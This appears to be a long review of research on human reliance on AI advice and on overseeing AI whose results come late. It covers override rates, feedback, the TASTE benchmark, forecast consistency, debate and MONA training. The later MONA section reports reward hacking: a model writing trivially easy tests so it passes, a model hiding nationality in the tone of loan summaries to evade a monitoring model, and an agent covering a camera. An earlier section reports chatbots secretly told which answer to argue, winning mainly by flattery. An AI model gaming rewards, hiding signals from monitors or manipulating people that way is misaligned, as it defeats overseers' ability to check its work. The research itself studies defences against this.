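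Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding did harm more than twice as often as it helped. Their final accuracy was about 64%, while always following the AI would have given 75%. Their overrides weren't quite random, though, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice.

| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy |
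|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The fuller display made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Calculated from these rates with the signal detection formulas, d′ rises only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. (The rates include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they aren't comparable with the 34% in the ten datasets.) Accuracy improved because this AI was better at the task than the participants. If it had been worse, the same display would probably have lowered their accuracy.

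People seem to have treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. Yet the AI was no more likely to be right in those cases, and both verdicts came from the same model. Showing people that the verdicts disagreed had no effect. But the participants were amateurs who never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't find out how reliable agreement was.

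Other evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, while AutoAnalysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it provided them. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, efforts to get people to rely on AI appropriately helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all of those studies used novices.

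Explanations may be more useful when they help people check a machine's answer than when they describe its reasoning. Courts in Los Angeles must check a long list of legal requirements before ruling against people who haven't responded to a debt claim, and staff have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the court file. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with it. They gained most on requirements that involved a long search through documents. Readers can check a highlighted date against the deadline in seconds, but they can't confirm a forecast that a programme will cut crime by reading a passage in a file.

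### Information or recommendations in trauma care

Some researchers would rather have AI organise information and leave the conclusion to people, much as Klein recommended in 1988. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with AI recommendations in an online experiment with 35 doctors and other medical staff from six US health systems. Each participant listened to reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

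Participants had no AI support for some cases. For others, a display collected the child's injuries and vital signs as the report went on. For a third set, the same display also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
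| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the display with recommendations clearly beat having no AI, and it didn't slow people down. But the last row doesn't show whether adding recommendations to the information helped. Most people also settled on their final answer before the report ended, when no recommendation had yet appeared. Those early answers were already 64% accurate with the recommendation display, compared with 55% for information alone and 56% for no AI. The recommendations can't have caused that difference directly, so part of the measured benefit may be due to chance.

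The recommendations rarely changed anyone's mind. Of the 66 people who had a wrong answer when a right recommendation appeared, 15 switched, an adoption rate of 23%. Of the 31 who had a right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, 29 kept it, a resistance rate of 94%. This is a more extreme version of the pattern in the ten datasets. Some participants found it useful to be made to reconsider, while others ignored the recommendations because they didn't know how the system had been trained.

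In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can help in more ways than by giving people recommendations to accept or reject. They gave 25 physicians several kinds of information about patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information influenced the physicians' thinking in different ways, for example by resolving a contradiction or prompting them to consider an alternative. The study did not examine whether their treatment decisions improved.

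### Skill, a first judgement and feedback

Skill at the task helps in both arrangements. People who identify birds well can judge an AI's suggestions about birds, and skilled tie-breakers settle disagreements better. But feeling skilled does not guarantee good judgment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in a small sample of 27 people, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after controlling for whether the person's and the AI's answers were correct. Relying on confidence this way makes sense only for people whose confidence tracks their accuracy, and Kahneman's officer assessments show how badly confidence can mislead.

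When people make a judgement before seeing the machine's advice, they preserve information that would be lost if they simply deferred to it. However, Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which making people answer first left them, like Ben, more reluctant to accept both right and wrong advice, without helping them tell the two apart. The tie-breaker method avoids this by giving the disagreement to someone who has no earlier answer to defend.

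Dividing the work between people and AI can also keep their judgements independent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested help from an AI on 122 difficult questions. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The paper treats this gap as a sign of over-reliance, though people did no worse with help on the questions the AI got wrong. The gap didn't appear when people answered parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer. AutoAnalysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

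Feedback has the clearest experimental support as a way to help people tell good machine advice from bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot that had secretly been told which answer to argue for. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, people couldn't tell the two apart, and the chatbots persuaded them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

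The questions were deliberately hard, and students in an earlier test got only 47% right when choosing between two answers. People had little knowledge to check the chatbot against, which may be why they resisted wrong advice less than the people in the ten datasets did. The chatbots could also argue for their answers, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

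Lack of feedback may also explain some of the poor results in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in that meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 SD worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI did 0.30 SD better, although the plausible range for that figure includes zero.

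None of those studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The idea is still plausible, because an explanation gives people something to look for, and with feedback they can check whether it predicts the AI's mistakes. As with intuition, though, people can learn this only if the cues are reliable and the feedback is quick and clear.

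## How to judge advice whose results come late or never

People learn which advice to trust mainly by seeing how it turns out, but for some decisions they can't do that. Suppose an education ministry asks an AI system whether to halve class sizes for five-year-olds so that they will earn more as adults. The first of those children will turn 30 in 25 years. By then the minister will have retired, and many other things will have affected the children's earnings.

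The ministry has to decide now whether the advice is good. Officials who can't foresee the consequences themselves can judge it only by how it looks, so they may favour a fluent report or one that agrees with them. If a developer then trains the system on their ratings, it will produce more reports like that.

Specialists can make this mistake even in their own field. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 choices that clinicians made between pairs of AI answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Surface features explained slightly more of their preferences than differences in safety did. The clinicians also rated the answers on separate criteria, including safety, so a hospital could at least ask them about safety directly, whereas asking officials directly about earnings in 25 years wouldn't help much.

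### Checking and producing

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. A mathematical proof can take decades to find, but once it is written in a formal language, a computer can check it quickly. Anyone can then rely on the result without understanding the proof or trusting whoever wrote it.

Advice about class sizes is harder to check. Officials can check the report's arithmetic and citations, much as court staff can check a highlighted date, but the conclusion could still be wrong even if the arithmetic and citations are right. To check the conclusion, they would have to work out how smaller classes affect earnings over 25 years, which is about as hard as making the original forecast.

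AI safety research includes both kinds of work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) contrasts "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can measure, with questions such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

AI is already very good at tasks with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Their methods were scored on public benchmarks, and the best ones beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the computing.

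### The TASTE test

Models do much worse when they have to judge research that has no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a model could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other.

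The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that people with similar experience would agree 77% of the time. Chance could explain the results of the other 18 models. These included Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents that had beaten the 28 researchers, and Claude Opus 5, even though it is newer than Fable 5.

The models' mistakes resemble those of an official who rewards good presentation. The models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question it responded to, although their instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

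TASTE measures agreement with researchers, though, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, counting judgements of every level of confidence, so the 77% applies only to pairs that people found fairly clear. With 92 pairs and 19 models, one model could reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests some skill.

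*TASTE* is good evidence that a model can excel at research with a measurable result and still be a poor judge of which research experts would choose, even though, as a reader objected in the comments, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might help both. Similarly, *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges' rankings of research proposals agreed less with a human panel than individual reviewers' rankings did, and that a model could give scores close to the panel's average while ranking the proposals differently.

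The ministry therefore can't assume that a second AI system will judge the first one's advice well. It can test the advice in other ways before the children grow up, but none of them can fully replace the results.

### A track record on short-term questions

The ministry could ask several advisers many questions whose answers will soon be known, then rely on whichever adviser does best. If one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, each has to answer about 170 questions before a gap of that size is statistically significant. No ministry makes 170 decisions about class sizes, so most of the questions have to be about other subjects.

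Backtests can produce a record quickly, provided the answers don't leak. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) repeated old searches after the events. Despite date filters, the results all but gave away the outcome for up to 92% of questions. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked AI agents 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026 and screened out anything published later. The best agents scored 57 to 58 on the Brier Index, where answering 50% every time scores 50. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than if they had answered 50%.

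A record like this also shows which kinds of mistakes to look for. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes preferred unofficial reports to newer official ones, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. An official could check the report on class sizes for the same mistakes straight away. The report might, for example, rely on a study of teenagers.

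Whether short-term accuracy carries over to the long term depends on the subject. Tetlock's specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as accurate forecasting 25 years ahead as five, but forecasts of border changes got clearly worse over the longer period. When forecasting measles, more capable language models did better than less capable ones two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead, so a ministry that chose its adviser by short-term results would have received worse long-term forecasts.

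The ministry could get closer to its real question by asking the adviser to predict the results of education trials that are due to report soon. But those trials mostly measure something like next year's test scores. A school can raise scores by drilling pupils for the test, which may do nothing for their earnings at 30. An adviser could predict scores very well and still be wrong about earnings, and the ministry couldn't tell from the adviser's record.

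### Consistency between related forecasts

Some errors can be found before any results arrive, because related probabilities must be consistent with each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adviser who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong.

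The table adds a second adviser and uses hypothetical true chances of 40% and 30%. The last column shows the average squared distance from the true chances, which is the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster can avoid.

| Forecast | Wins by at least 1% | Wins by at least 5% | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| First adviser | 40% | 50% | 0.020 |
| First adviser, both set to the average | 45% | 45% | 0.0125 |
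| Second adviser | 90% | 85% | 0.276 |

The second adviser's forecasts are perfectly coherent but far less accurate. Incoherence proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but coherent forecasts can still be wrong. Checking for coherence also doesn't show which number to change. Setting both to 45% brings the pair closer to the truth overall but makes the correct forecast wrong.

AI forecasters fail such tests badly, partly because they usually answer each question separately. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions and related questions they added. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 22 percentage points away from 100%. When exactly one of several possible outcomes had to happen, the total was typically off by about 47 points.

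They then trained a small model to read all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The inconsistencies therefore seem most useful as a sign of where to re-examine the evidence. A language model without the special training removed every inconsistency, but its Brier score was 4% worse than the original forecasts'.

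The ministry could ask its adviser, in separate conversations, what pupils will earn with smaller classes, what they will earn without them, and how much difference the classes will make. If the third answer doesn't equal the difference between the first two, the adviser hasn't worked out the effect properly. This test is easy to run and worth running, but passing it will mean less once developers train systems to pass it.

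### Argument before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. If one system advising a minister cites a study in favour of smaller classes, the other might point out that the small classes in the study also had the best teachers. The minister might not have thought to ask about this but can easily have someone check it.

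Experiments have found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people answer questions about a story that only the debating models could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges. Debate was consistently better than hearing one model argue for an answer it had been assigned. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had extra information, but results were mixed when they didn't.

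All these questions had known answers, and in the story experiment the debaters could quote the text. Debaters arguing about what will happen by 2051 would have no such text to quote. The models were also much weaker than today's, which might be better at both finding flaws and hiding them.

TASTE provides newer evidence on arguments about questions that are hard to check, although there the judges themselves did the arguing. After researchers talked in pairs, their agreement with colleagues outside the conversation went from 53% to 49%, a difference small enough to be chance. But among judgements that researchers were strongly confident about, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% afterwards. The discussions may have done more to teach researchers when to be confident than to improve their average judgement.

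Baig and colleagues also recorded why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear up mistakes like these in minutes. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to things like importance and novelty. Two advisers debating class sizes would probably end up similarly divided, agreeing on what the studies found but not on whether the effects would last until age 30.

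Judges can also side with the better speaker even when that speaker is wrong. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback couldn't tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong. An opponent who points out errors should help, but not if both advisers learned from the same material and share the same mistake, because neither would then point it out to the minister.

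### Approving each step in advance

Developers can also change what they reward during training. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn rewards more likely. Ordinarily an action gets credit for everything that follows it, so training favours actions with a high total of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂ is the reward for the next one. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A system optimizing this total can find long plans that no person would have thought of. Some of these plans raise the reward without achieving what anyone wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an adviser rewarded for the results of next year's parent survey might learn to recommend rewording the survey.

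Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later rewards and replace them with an overseer's opinion. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training favours actions with a high value of

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what it leads to. Advice to reword the survey would then earn a reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea, regardless of next year's results. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

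Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, although both models had received the same feedback on each step.

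In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and a second model checking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. When the researchers switched the applicants' nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much less accurate, while those of the MONA model hardly changed.

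The third was a simple grid in which a program had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Programs that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera, then pushed both into the hole and collected the reward twice. With MONA, the program pushed in one block, as intended.

The overseer's approval must not depend on results, even indirectly. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the results of decisions that a fixed copy of a model made from the summaries. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

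MONA only removes the incentive to set up a reward that arrives later, so a model can still be rewarded for a single step that looks good but isn't. The programming model could still have cheated in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A persuasive but mistaken report on class sizes is also a single step, so officials who reward good presentation would still get more such reports.

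MONA also limits the system to plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving each move would have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Similarly, if nobody at the ministry can see why an unusual school policy would work, a system trained on their approval won't learn to recommend it.

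That drawback is worth accepting only when the results are an unreliable guide and the overseer can't trust their own ability to spot a harmful plan. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so rewarding the result is safe. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could still do only limited harm.

Overseers can foresee more by putting more work into each approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets or even whole research projects, since training doesn't need an answer within seconds. Overseers can use any evidence except what happened after the system acted. This restriction conflicts with one use of a track record, because a ministry that retrains its adviser on the past advice that turned out best is rewarding outcomes again. It could instead use the record only to decide how far to rely on the adviser.
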